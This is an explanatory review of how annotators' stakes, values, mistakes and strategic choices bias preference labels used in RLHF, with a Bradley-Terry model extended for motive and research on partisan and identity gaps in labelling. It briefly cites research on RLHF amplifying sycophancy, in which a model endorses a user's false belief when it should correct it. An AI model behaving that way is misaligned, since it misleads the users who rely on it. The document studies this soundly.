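# Diagnosing Motivated Judgments in Human Feedback Data for AI Training

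## Preference labels and what can bias them

Developers train artificial intelligence (AI) systems partly on human judgments. A company that builds a chatbot shows people two answers to the same question, asks which is better, and adjusts the chatbot to give more answers like the preferred one. The people comparing answers are called annotators, or raters. Each recorded choice is a preference label, and the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

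Annotators sometimes have a stake in which answer people accept. A landlord comparing two answers about rent control, for example, stands to gain or lose in money, standing or self-image if people come to accept one of them. A motivated label is one that shifts toward the conclusion the annotator would like to be true or would benefit from. It looks like any other label, and the difficulty is distinguishing it from one that reflects ignorance, different values, a deliberate tactic or nothing at all. Most of the relevant experiments come from outside AI training.

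### From comparison to training signal

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the method into three steps. First, the developer starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. Second, annotators compare the model's answers, and the developer trains a reward model on their choices. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score. Third, the language model produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm shifts the language model toward answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, adds a step for cases where several annotators have judged the same answers. Someone must merge their verdicts, by majority vote or another rule, before the reward model can learn from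 them.

Training can discard information about how strongly annotators preferred an answer. In an early project at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, annotators rated the strength of their preference between two answers on an eight-point scale, but the reward model learned only which answer they preferred. Weak and strong preferences therefore counted the same. This matters because a motive too weak to change a clear judgment can still decide a close one, and the resulting label counts as much as any other. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the labelled pairs, so any bias in the labels can still affect the model.

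By 2026 human labels are one training signal among several. In mathematics and programming, developers can automatically check an answer against a known solution or a set of tests and reward answers that pass. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) points out that such checks work only where a right answer exists. For open-ended tasks, developers increasingly use rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria, and have a second language model score each response against them. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes this approach as strongly dependent on the quality of the judge. AI judges can also make the pairwise comparisons that human labelers make. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs about a dollar or more, while one from an AI judge costs less than a cent. Yet leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and some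 studies get the best results by sending the difficult comparisons to people and the rest to AI judges.

Lambert also offers a rule of thumb that human labels are high in noise and low in bias, while AI-made labels are the reverse. But human labels are low in bias only if their errors are in different directions. Teachers may well err in the same direction when they judge whether an AI tutor can replace a teacher, a question no test suite can settle.

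### The Bradley-Terry model, with a term for motive

Most reward models rest on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. Each answer has a hidden score r, and the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The formula is easier to read in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of choosing A divided by the chance of choosing B:

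log-odds of choosing A = r_A − r_B

Equal scores give log-odds of 0 and an even split. A gap of 1 in A's favor means annotators choose A about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability the reward model gave the annotator's choice. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, because only the gaps matter.

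The annotator appears nowhere in this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists "no annotator effects" among the model's assumptions and adds that practice often violates them. One extra term makes room for a motive:

log-odds of choosing A = q + m·s

Here q is the quality gap as the annotator judges it, and it replaces r_A − r_B. The sign s is +1 if answer A favours the annotator and −1 if answer B does. The strength of the motive is m, which is zero for someone with no stake, and the formula then reduces to the original. A motive changes choices most when the answers seem close in quality. If m is 1, an annotator who sees no difference in quality will pick the favourable answer 73% of the time instead of 50%. If the annotator judges the favourable answer to be worse by 3, the motive raises its chances only from about 5% to 12%.

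Researchers have added related terms to the model for other purposes. *ABC-Align* (2026) simulates a biased labelling program by adding a random direction, multiplied by an adjustable strength, to the true scoring rule. Increasing the strength produces more wrong labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) lets the score depend on the annotator's state, such as strain after long exposure to distressing material. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) has the most similar term. It studies sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user it should have corrected, and defines annotator bias as the average log-odds with which annotators prefer an answer that endorses a user's false belief to one that corrects it. Positive log-odds indicate bias because the correction should be the better answer.

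On a contested question, nobody knows q in advance, and we can estimate only the sum q + m·s from the labels. A large sum may mean a much better answer or a strong motive. Collecting more pairwise labels without knowing who gave them does not resolve this. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that it is impossible to tell from pairwise choices alone which hidden types of annotator produced them. Comparing two groups who judge quality alike but have opposite stakes would help. Their log-odds would be q + m and q − m, so half the sum of the two is q and half the difference is m.

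### One label, five possible sources

Suppose a developer asks a language model "Can AI tutors replace teachers?" and collects two answers. Answer A argues that they cannot, because much of teaching consists of keeping children interested and noticing when something is wrong at home. Answer B argues that they can for most subjects, and at lower cost. Suppose also that 73% of the teachers in the annotator pool prefer A, compared with 50% of the non-teachers. In log-odds, these preferences are about 1 and 0. If both groups see the two answers as equally good, and non-teachers have no stake, then the teachers' motive to prefer A has a strength of 1. But the teachers may instead have no such motive and judge A to be better by that amount because of their classroom experience. The percentages are equally consistent with both explanations.

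A teacher who chose A may have a motive. Her livelihood and her pride in her craft depend on A being right, so she reads its arguments charitably and B's with suspicion. She believes her label and may not be aware of the motive. A stake can also be smaller than a job. Shapira and colleagues mention raters who favour whichever response matches a belief they already hold. A developer who wants to know which answer is better would try to estimate the m·s part of her label and remove it, while one who wants to know what teachers care about might prefer to keep it.

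She may instead have made an honest mistake. Answer A cites a trial in which pupils learned nothing from an AI tutor, and she has no way of knowing that the trial never took place. She would have believed an invented trial about dentistry just as readily. Better information, more time and better-qualified annotators all help with this kind of mistake, and so does a majority vote. Coyne notes that on matters of fact a developer can defend majority rule with Condorcet's argument that many independent judges who are each right more often than not will very probably be right as a group. In such cases, agreement between annotators is a sensible sign of quality.

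Neither remedy suits a difference in values. The teacher and a non-teacher may agree on all the facts, including that pupils do equally well in examinations either way, and still disagree because she thinks the purpose of school is to teach children to live with other people, while he thinks it is to teach subjects such as algebra. Outvoting her would settle the matter without correcting any error. According to Coyne, what the developer should do depends on the annotators' role. If they merely stand in for the designers, the designers may overrule her. If they provide evidence of what a community thinks, the developer should keep the percentages on each side, not just the majority answer. If they have some authority to decide, as a jury does, the main concern is whether the selection of annotators and the vote are fair. Developers seldom say which role they intend, and Lambert, in *Lecture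 8*, still lists as an open question whether annotators follow their instructions or their own values.

Some apparent differences in annotators' values are only misunderstandings. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of "helpful", which one annotator takes to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each may apply their reading with perfect consistency, and a clearer instruction would resolve the disagreement.

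The label may also be strategic. Our teacher thinks B is the better answer but marks A because she knows that her choice will help to train a chatbot that school boards consult. Unlike the motivated annotator, she knows that the label misstates her judgment, so giving her facts or asking her to reflect will not change it. The developer needs a rule for combining labels that gives annotators nothing to gain by misreporting. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that two existing methods for learning from annotators with diverse preferences do not meet this requirement. In one of them, a single strategic annotator can, in the worst case, do unlimited damage to the result by overstating a preference about a feature of the answers that no annotator actually cares about. These proofs do not show how often annotators misreport strategically.

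Finally, the annotator may have no view and choose a response only because the form requires an answer. Survey researchers call this a non-attitude. In 1964, Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated. Ghafouri and colleagues report non-attitudes in existing AI preference data too. They argue that such answers carry no information about values, and that developers should drop them or give them less weight.

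Ghafouri and colleagues grant that a richer model could include a separate parameter for each annotator to account for these differences, but they argue that different sources of a label need different treatment, which an extra parameter does not supply. For example, a parameter for the teacher's leaning toward A would take the same value whether the leaning came from her interests or from her view of what schools are for. Real cases are also less clear-cut than these five. Someone who wants A to be true may check the figures in B but not those in A, and end up with a false belief partly because of her motive.

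### Why more labels do not remove a shared motive

Averaging over many annotators effectively reduces random error. If annotators' errors are independent and as likely to favour A as B, the uncertainty in the average falls with the square root of the number of labels, so collecting a hundred times as many labels cuts it to a tenth. Random clicking pulls the result toward an even split but does not change which answer wins.

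A shared motive, by contrast, shifts the average label by an amount that doesn't shrink as more labels are collected. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk work out the arithmetic for annotators under strain, but it also applies to annotators with a stake in the answer. If a fraction f of the labels comes from people whose probability of choosing A has shifted by δ, the average shifts by f·δ. Suppose two answers are equally good and teachers make up a fifth of the annotators. If 73% of teachers choose A and everyone else splits evenly, A wins 54.6% of the time. The standard error of that figure is about 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 labels and 0.16 with 100,000. The extra labels make the estimate more precise, but it stays 4.6 points above the 50% expected for equally good answers. A reward model that fits these labels scores A about 0.19 higher than an equally good answer, and optimisation can widen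 that gap.

This shift can occur even if the teachers label alone and in good faith, because they all lean the same way. Where annotators also share an employer, a region or a schedule, their labels become correlated, and a large pool gives the developer less information than its size suggests. In an illustration by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 inside each group, yield as much information as 48 independent ones. Nobody has directly measured this correlation among RLHF annotators, so the figure shows only how quickly the loss of information could grow. The usual agreement checks also miss the shift, because teachers with a common motive agree with one another. In a pool made up mostly of teachers, such a check would flag the annotators who aren't teachers.

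The developer could partly correct the bias by balancing the pool, with one salesman of tutoring software for every teacher. Suppose A really is better by 1 and both groups have motives of strength 1. Teachers then choose A 88% of the time and salesmen 50%. The average is 69%, compared with 73% for annotators without a stake, so the balanced pool still understates A's advantage. Balancing also requires the developer to know who has which stake and how strongly each feels it, which can't be learned from the labels.

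### Four diagnostics

To separate a motive from other causes of the same labels, researchers need a comparison that varies the motive and as little else as possible. An identity contrast compares the labels that different groups, here teachers and non-teachers, give to the same pair of answers. A stake manipulation randomly assigns which answer benefits the annotator, for instance by promising half of them a bonus if a panel accepts A and the other half a bonus if it accepts B, so that s varies but q, on average, does not. An accuracy incentive pays annotators when their label matches a known or agreed answer. This should weaken both a motive and carelessness, but it cannot give annotators knowledge they lack. A neutral control item has the same form and difficulty as the contested one but no stake for the annotator, such as whether AI can replace pharmacists. The gap between teachers and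 non-teachers on that item indicates how much the two groups differ without a motive.

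## Comparing annotators of different identities

An identity contrast is the easiest of the four diagnostics to run, because the developer only has to ask annotators who they are. Researchers have used it mostly on toxic language, where people rate single posts for offensiveness, racism or hatred, and more recently on the output of language models. Groups label differently in these studies, though the gaps range from large to barely detectable. In almost every case, several explanations fit the data.

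### Racial attitudes and toxicity ratings

The best-known example is *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), which reports two online studies in the United States. In the first, 641 people rated the same 15 posts for how offensive and how racist they were. About 29% of the raters were conservative and 59% liberal, and 13% were Black and 85% white. Five posts were anti-Black without swearing (one began "Where is white history month?"). Five were everyday posts in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans, and five contained swearwords. The raters then answered questionnaires about their attitudes, including a standard scale of racist beliefs that measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities.

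Raters with higher scores on that scale found the anti-Black posts less racist. The correlation was −0.57, so racist beliefs accounted for about a third of the variation in these ratings. Conservatism had a correlation of −0.44 and accounted for about a fifth. The rater's own race mattered much less. Black raters gave the posts an average of 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and white raters 3.59, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they found the posts.

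The correlation changed sign for posts in African American English. Raters with more racist beliefs rated these posts as slightly more racist, but the correlation was only 0.09, so those beliefs accounted for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. The correlation with conservatism was even weaker and just missed statistical significance.

The second study was closer to routine labelling work. Its 173 raters covered 571 posts, with two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black raters on each. Racist beliefs were again associated with lower ratings for anti-Black posts, but conservatism on its own no longer was, at least not significantly. Conservatives rated the posts in African American English as both more offensive and more racist. Together, the two studies support the usual summary that conservatism lowers ratings of anti-Black posts and raises ratings of Black dialect,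 but the finding on anti-Black posts depends on the first study and the finding on dialect mainly on the second.

The change of sign rules out the possibility that conservatives were simply harder to offend, because they would then have given lower ratings to both kinds of post. But it doesn't establish a motive. Someone who believes that discrimination against Black Americans ended long ago will see the question about white history month as fair, and will call it harmless whether or not they want it to be. The scale and the rating task come close to measuring the same thing. Sap and colleagues measured what raters believed, but not what they stood to gain.

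### Party and sexual orientation

A later study, *Hope vs. Hate* (Pofcher, Homan and colleagues, 2025), included raters with an obvious personal stake. It collected 3,750 YouTube comments on American television news about LGBTQ+ issues. One Republican, one Democrat and one independent labelled each comment as positive, negative or neutral towards LGBTQ+ people, or as irrelevant. Of the 375 raters, 98 said they were LGBTQ+.

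The measure of agreement was Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.477 between Democrats and independents, 0.408 between Democrats and Republicans, 0.396 between Republicans and independents, and 0.449 between LGBTQ+ raters and everyone else. Pofcher and colleagues conclude that political leaning divided the raters more than sexual orientation did.

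That is the right order, but the differences are small. The comparison also mixes the two identities, since LGBTQ+ raters are unlikely to be spread evenly across the parties. A cleaner test would compare LGBTQ+ Republicans with other Republicans. Because each comment had only one rater from each party, we also can't tell how often two Republicans would have agreed. If that figure were also about 0.4, the party gap would be ordinary disagreement between individuals.

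The LGBTQ+ figure is more interesting for the question of motive. These raters are the people hostile comments hurt and a good filter would protect. If a personal stake were the main influence on the labels, their labels should have differed most from those of other raters, but they did not. Party loyalty may also be a stake, since a Republican may want to see a comment from the Republican side as reasonable.

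One of the published disagreements shows how hard such labels are to interpret. A commenter thanked someone for a story that highlights "how messed up the treatment is for Trans people". The Democrat and the independent marked the comment as positive, and the Republican marked it as negative. The Republican may have disliked the comment's sympathy for trans people, or may have taken "treatment" to mean medical care and, in good faith, marked the comment as negative because it seemed to attack transgender medicine.

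Whatever their source, the gaps carry over into models trained on the labels. Pofcher and colleagues trained separate classifiers on the labels from Democrats, Republicans and independents, then ran all three on 50,000 new comments from each news channel. The Democratic and independent classifiers had an agreement score of 0.670, while the Republican classifier scored about 0.57 with each of them.

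### Ratings of chatbot answers

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to RLHF, because its raters judged a language model's answers and knew that their ratings would help train future models. The 1,095 participants, about half American and half German, each rated five answers to questions about gender. They used five-point scales for toxicity, stereotypical bias, sensitivity, emotional awareness and helpfulness.

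Men rated the answers 18% less toxic and 21% less stereotyped than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. People in their fifties rated them 41% less helpful than the youngest group did. These percentages come from a regression for ordered ratings, where they normally describe changes in odds, so 18% is much less than a fifth of the scale. Each effect appeared on only some of the scales. For example, there was no significant difference in toxicity ratings by political leaning or in helpfulness ratings by gender.

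Motive is a plausible explanation for only some of these results. Men might prefer not to see an insult to women as toxic, but it is much less clear what a conservative gains by judging a chatbot emotionally aware, or what a 55-year-old gains by judging it unhelpful. Since gaps of similar size appear where annotators have no obvious stake, the size of a gap is a poor sign of motive.

Members of the same group also disagreed a great deal. Agreement on toxicity within groups ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black raters, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even so, a modest average difference between groups was enough to change the model. When Ali and colleagues trained models on one group's ratings at a time, the results differed by 3 to 5 percentage points. Models trained on women's ratings, for example, produced less toxic answers than models trained on men's.

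### When opposed groups agree

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall found that supporters of opposing American parties largely agreed about political slant in language models. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), they collected 180,126 judgments from 10,007 Americans, who compared 24 models' answers to questions on 30 political topics side by side without knowing which model had written them. Supporters of both parties saw nearly all the models as leaning towards the Democrats.

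*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that Republicans saw a stronger left-wing slant than Democrats did. Republicans saw it in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats saw it in seven. Hall's *AI's Political Architecture* describes a later round in which Democrats saw a left-wing slant in three of five major models.

This result is evidence against a strong partisan motive. A Democrat who wanted left-leaning answers to pass as common sense would deny that they lean left, and most Democrats did not deny this. In the earlier formula, the part that the two groups share is large and the difference between them is small. That difference could reflect a weak motive on one side or both, or different ideas about where the political centre lies.

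Such agreement does not prove that the label is right. Annotators from both parties may have heard the same news stories about "woke AI" and judged the answers with those in mind. Hall warns that people may see an inaccurate answer as neutral or an accurate one as biased. Opposed groups can also share an interest unrelated to what divides them. For example, Republican and Democratic annotators all have a stake in whether AI can replace human annotators, so their agreement on that question does not show whether the stake influenced their labels. Two influences can also cancel out. Teachers might have a motive to favour the sceptical answer about AI tutors but also be better than other people at spotting its weak arguments, so that their labels match everyone else's by accident.

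The same respondents also rated the quality of the answers. Republicans and Democrats each rated answers slanted toward their own party higher than respondents from the other party did. Either partisan motives or sincere political values would produce this pattern. Also, because respondents rated both slant and quality, someone who thought an answer was poor may have called it slanted for that reason. All the groups rated answers without a slant highest, which suggests that party loyalty played a fairly small part in their quality ratings.

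### How little demographics predict

A real gap between group averages can still reveal little about any one annotator. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this with 147,297 labels that 2,614 people gave for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. They trained a language model to predict each person's label from the text alone, the text plus the person's age, gender, race and education, or the text plus an ID number for that person.

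When the model had already seen other labels from the same annotators, their demographic details improved its predictions a little, and their identification numbers helped far more. Adding the demographics to the identification numbers improved predictions by almost nothing. The demographics were nearly useless for annotators whose labels the model had never seen. Most of their earlier benefit had come from annotators whose rare combination of traits identified them individually.

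The four traits did not include political leaning or occupation, so these results don't cover the identities most likely to involve a stake. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites Deng and colleagues' analysis of eight datasets, which partly fills this gap. In that analysis, political leaning, income, location and other observable traits together explained only a limited part of the variation between annotators.

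Some earlier findings of demographic differences may result from treating every rating as independent, even when one person gave many of them. In one set of Reddit comments, 262 people supplied about 13,000 offensiveness ratings, and such an analysis can mistake a few harsh older raters for an effect of age. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed this dataset and three others on harmful language, using a model that gives each annotator and each item its own baseline. In the two datasets that they analysed whole, no demographic trait had a detectable effect by itself, although an earlier analysis of the Reddit comments had found effects of age, gender, race and education. Their method shrinks small and uncertain effects towards zero, so it may have missed some real ones.

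The remaining effects mostly involved combinations of factors. Older raters of the Reddit comments reacted more strongly to hateful words than younger raters. In a hate speech dataset, age mattered mainly at the political extremes, where older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, and older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals.

Motives should also produce such combinations, because an annotator has a stake only in particular questions. Suppose that one item in fifty is about replacing teachers, and that 73% of teachers choose the sceptical answer on it, compared with 50% of other people. If the two groups do not differ on the other 49 items, the gap over the whole dataset is less than half a percentage point, and an analyst would report that occupation hardly matters. A weak overall effect is therefore poor evidence that annotators have no motives. *Assessing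 the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) gives a real example of a large group difference despite a small overall effect of demographics. In its data on sexist tweets, the tweets themselves accounted for 92% of the variation in labels. Yet the odds of labelling a tweet as sexist were only about a seventeenth as high for annotators from Africa as for the comparison group.

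The same example shows why a developer should not discount a label just because a teacher gave it. Half of the teachers would have chosen the sceptical answer with no motive, so of every 73 who chose it, about 50 would have done so anyway, and the label does not show which ones.

### What else separates the groups

Groups of annotators that differ in their stakes nearly always differ in other ways that affect labels, most commonly in their prior beliefs. A rater who believes a certain group is hostile will take an ambiguous joke by one of its members as a threat, even if they wished the belief weren't true. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) describes a way to deal with this. Participants first rated eight social groups on traits such as friendliness, then judged whether posts that mentioned those groups attacked the group's dignity. With both measures, a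 researcher can check whether a gap between, for example, conservatives and liberals remains among people who began with the same opinion of the group.

Experience also produces gaps. Maurer and colleagues found signs that women rate comments containing slurs about prostitution as more toxic than men do. Women are the usual targets of these slurs, so they may know better than men how the words are used and how much they hurt. If so, the women's labels are more accurate, and correcting them for "motive" would remove knowledge from the data. The teachers' classroom experience is also knowledge of this kind.

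Raters may also misjudge a post because they don't know its dialect. A rater who doesn't know that many Black speakers use a reclaimed form of a racial slur among friends may honestly mistake a friendly post for a racist one. In the second study by Sap and colleagues, conservatives gave clearly higher racism ratings to posts that contained this word, and the effect was more than twice as large as for African American English in general. But white and Black raters in the first study did not differ significantly in how offensive they found posts in the dialect. Race may be a poor stand-in for familiarity, since many non-Black people now use the dialect online and Black Americans vary in how they view it. It would be better to ask raters whether they understand a post.

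Annotators may also read the instructions differently. Sap and colleagues did not define racism because they wanted people's own perceptions. They suggest that some raters consider any mention of race racist, and those raters would give high racism ratings to posts that merely sound Black. Ali and colleagues defined their terms and still found gaps, but their definition of toxicity includes "rudeness" and "disrespect", which men and women may judge differently. Clearer instructions might shrink the gap in both studies, but they probably wouldn't remove a motive.

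Finally, a gap between groups may arise because they happened to label different items. In the hate speech data, Maurer and colleagues found that Hindu annotators seemed to react differently to slang and misspelled words. On checking the items, they saw that more Hindu annotators had by chance received posts full of such words, and had mostly rated them as not hateful. The apparent effect of religion came from how the posts were assigned. Giving all groups the same items prevents this.

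### A gap that follows who gains

Comparing annotators of different identities is more informative when a group benefits from the sceptical answer on some items and the optimistic answer on others. Suppose the developer adds a second question, "Can AI take over marking and paperwork?" Here the optimistic answer benefits teachers, because it promises them shorter hours. Teachers who are just sceptical about AI will prefer the sceptical answer to both questions, while teachers motivated by self-interest will prefer the sceptical answer about replacement and the optimistic one about paperwork.

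Let d be the teachers' general scepticism compared with other people's, and m the strength of their motive, both in log-odds of choosing the sceptical answer. If non-teachers have no stake, the gap between the groups is

replacement question: d + m

paperwork question: d − m

If the gaps are 1.0 and 0.8, then d is 0.9 and m is 0.1, and scepticism explains nearly all of both gaps. If they are 1.0 and −0.6, then d is 0.2 and m is 0.8. One pair of questions would prove little, because teachers may have good reason to think that marking is mechanical and teaching is not. With dozens of questions on different subjects, it becomes harder to find honest beliefs that would match the teachers' interests every time.

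The answers in Ali and colleagues' study would allow this sort of test. The extended version of the paper lists the instructions used to generate them. Some told the model to answer as a Republican voter or a believer in patriarchy, and others asked for empathy or a focus on equality. If political loyalty affects ratings, the gap between conservatives and liberals should reverse between the Republican answers and the equality ones. The published regression can't show such a reversal, because it lets the average rating vary with the instruction but assumes the same political gap for every instruction. The German raters would make a useful comparison, because a German conservative may share many of a Republican's values but has much less reason to defend the Republican Party. If the reversal were stronger among Americans, that would suggest that loyalty explains it more than values do.

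Hate speech researchers can make the equivalent comparison by matching annotators with the targets of the posts. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) uses data on the age and other characteristics of both. With such data, an analyst can check whether members of a group judge attacks on that group more strictly than other annotators do. Either experience or self-interest could explain this pattern, because people usually know the insults aimed at them.

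To separate the effect of experience from the effect of a stake, the developer needs annotators who have the experience without the stake. Retired teachers know classrooms but no longer have a job to lose. If they label like working teachers, the gap between working teachers and other annotators probably comes from knowledge or professional pride. If they label like everyone else, the threat to income becomes a better explanation, though retired teachers are also older and may never have seen an AI tutor in use. It would be further evidence for that explanation if the gap grew with the size of the stake, for instance if it were larger for teachers whose schools are replacing staff with software than for those with secure posts. None of these patterns is conclusive when people bring their own stakes to the task, so some experimenters assign the stakes at random.

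### What to record about annotators

A developer cannot run most of these tests on a dataset that contains only majority labels and a summary of the annotators' demographics. The tests need every individual label, with codes identifying the annotator and the item. Maurer and colleagues add to this list the batch in which the item appeared, which none of their four datasets recorded. Each item also needs a note of which groups would gain from each answer. Ideally, these notes come from people who have not seen the labels, because an analyst who has seen the labels may recognise a stake only where the groups already differ.

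The useful facts about annotators are more specific than age or race. They include occupation, financial interests, political party and strength of attachment to it, relevant experience, familiarity with the dialect, and prior beliefs about the question. Collecting these facts need not take long. For their second study, Sap and colleagues cut each attitude questionnaire to the single question that had best predicted ratings in the first study.

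Questions about the particular item can be even more useful. In the largest dataset that Maurer and colleagues examined, the only annotator characteristics that predicted ratings in all three samples were whether people minded seeing a comment and whether they thought it should be removed. Those answers are so similar to a toxicity rating that they hardly explain it. A developer looking for motives would do better to ask annotators which answer they hope is true and how much it would matter to them.

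The number of labels per item also matters. Ali and colleagues had about three raters for each answer, and Pofcher and colleagues had one from each party for each comment. This is enough to estimate the average gap over many items, but not to identify the items where it appears. One of the datasets that Maurer and colleagues used has about 32 labels per item, which makes it feasible to compare two large groups on individual items.

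Annotators who are asked about their hopes or loyalties before labeling may choose labels that match their answers, while those asked afterwards may adjust their answers to fit their labels. A developer can ask half of the annotators before the task and half after it, then compare the two groups.

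## Randomly changing the annotator's side or stake

Randomly assigning a stake to annotators separates it from the experience and opinions that usually come with it. If annotators who gain from answer A then label differently from those who gain from answer B, by more than chance would explain, the assignment must be the cause. It is less clear what the assignment changed in the annotators. A party name on a text, a side to argue for, and an employer can all shift labels, but not always through a motive.

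### Party names on political texts

The simplest experiments change only a cue in the text, not the annotator's own situation. In *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017) gave ten coders (political scientists' term for annotators) 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos. They removed every hint of who had written each statement, then randomly inserted the name of one of four parties or no name. The same sentence about a "modern and objective immigration policy" could begin "We Greens", "We Social Democrats" or just "We". Coders marked each statement as positive towards immigration, negative, or neutral or unclear.

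*Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024) reports that the Greens' name made a positive code 22 percentage points more likely, with nearly all of the increase coming from statements that would otherwise have been coded as neutral. The shift was about 1 in log-odds, as large as the effect of the teachers' imagined motive in the earlier example. The name of the radical-right Freedom Party shifted codes by about 0.8 log-odds in the negative direction. The names of the two centre parties had no detectable effect, but the standard error was 0.2, so the experiment could have missed a modest one.

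These coders had no obvious reason to want a sentence to be friendly to immigrants, but they knew where the parties stood. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer conclude that the coders used party names as a shortcut when a statement was ambiguous. A sentence such as "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants" probably means one thing from the Greens and another from the Freedom Party, so the name may even have made some codes more accurate. The null result for the centre parties fits this explanation, because knowing that a sentence comes from a centre party doesn't help much in interpreting it. If the coders had been motivated, those who vote Green would have read the Greens' sentences more charitably than those who dislike the party, but ten coders are too few to test for that difference.

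Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, repeated the experiment with four language models that OpenAI and Meta had released in 2023 and 2024. Each model labelled all five versions of the 200 statements ten times. The party names shifted the models' labels in the same directions as the coders' labels, but by more. When both sets of labels were analysed in the same way, the Greens' name raised the chance of a positive label by about 46 percentage points for the models, twice the increase for the coders. The models also responded to the names of the centre parties. Telling the models to ignore the party did not remove the effect. The effect largely disappeared on 200 statements from parliamentary debates and press releases about less divisive subjects, where the party name gives a reader little idea of what to expect.

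A language model has no vote and no job to protect, but it still follows the cue because party names and party positions occur together in its training text. Since that association is enough to produce the whole pattern, a cue effect in human annotators is only weak evidence of a motive. The annotators could still have one, since people may reach the same label differently than models do, and the models learned from text whose authors had motives of their own. Replacing human annotators with AI judges may make cue effects worse. Hiding who wrote or endorsed an answer would deal with these effects in both human and AI judges.

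### Why a cue changes beliefs as well as motives

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, raise this problem for two standard kinds of experiment. In a party-cue experiment, people read identical information endorsed by either a party they like or one they dislike. In an outcome-switching experiment, they read about research with identical methods but either a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion. Researchers have often treated the difference between the two groups as the effect of motive. That inference is valid only if the random assignment affects people's answers solely through the motive, a requirement called excludability. Tappin and colleagues argue that both designs often violate it, because the assignment also changes other things that affect people's reasoning.

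A small calculation shows how this can happen in outcome switching. Imagine a teacher who is 90% sure, from what she has seen in classrooms, that pupils learn less from AI tutors than from teachers. She also thinks that half of all education studies are sound and report the truth, while the other half are so badly run that their conclusions are coin tosses. If a study reports that AI tutors do worse, Bayes' rule gives a probability that it is sound of

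0.45 / (0.45 + 0.25) = 64%

If the same study reports that AI tutors do better, the probability is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.25) = 17%

She has judged identical methods very differently without wanting either conclusion to be true. A motive may have influenced her initial 90%, but the experiment cannot show that.

Endorsements raise the same difficulty. Suppose the developer puts "Recommended by the national teachers' union" on answer A for a randomly chosen half of the teachers. Some of them will want the union to be right, and others will reason that it knows a lot about schools. The endorsement raises a teacher's log-odds of choosing A by c + m, where c is the weight she gives it as information and m is the strength of any motive it triggers. Randomising the endorsement changes both at once, so comparing the two groups' labels can't separate them.

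Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, use the order of information to look for a motive. For someone who follows Bayes' rule, in the simplest case,

log-odds of final belief = log-odds of initial belief + weight of endorsement + weight of argument

If a reader simply adds up the information, the order in which she sees it doesn't matter. But an endorsement from her own side should influence a motivated reader more if she sees it before the arguments, because once she knows what her side wants, she can dismiss the opposing arguments as she reads them.

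Their first experiment asked 1,500 American Democrats and Republicans how likely they would be to vote for six real ballot proposals. Each proposal had supporters and opponents in both parties, so Little and Nunnari could truthfully show either two Democratic supporters and two Republican opponents, or the reverse. People were about 12 points more likely to support a proposal when their own party appeared to endorse it than when the other party did. Replacing an unfavourable argument with a favourable one raised support by less than half as much. Participants also found arguments more persuasive when they matched their existing views. Earlier researchers had often taken such results as evidence of motivated reasoning, but whether participants saw the endorsements before or after the arguments made no detectable difference. The estimated extra effect of seeing the endorsements first was slightly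 below zero, and the data rule out an effect much above 1 point.

This is good evidence that the endorsement did not distort how people read the arguments, at least on little-known proposals with no settled party line. It is weaker evidence against motives in general. The m·s term in the earlier formula adds the same amount to the final judgment however the annotator read the answers, so it does not show up in the order. Some of the 12 points may be loyalty of this kind.

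### Assigning people a side

An annotator who is assigned a side by coin toss learns nothing from it about which answer is better, so c is zero in the notation above. Randomly assigning a side or stake therefore avoids the main objection to cues, provided that annotators know the assignment was random or have no reason to infer anything from it.

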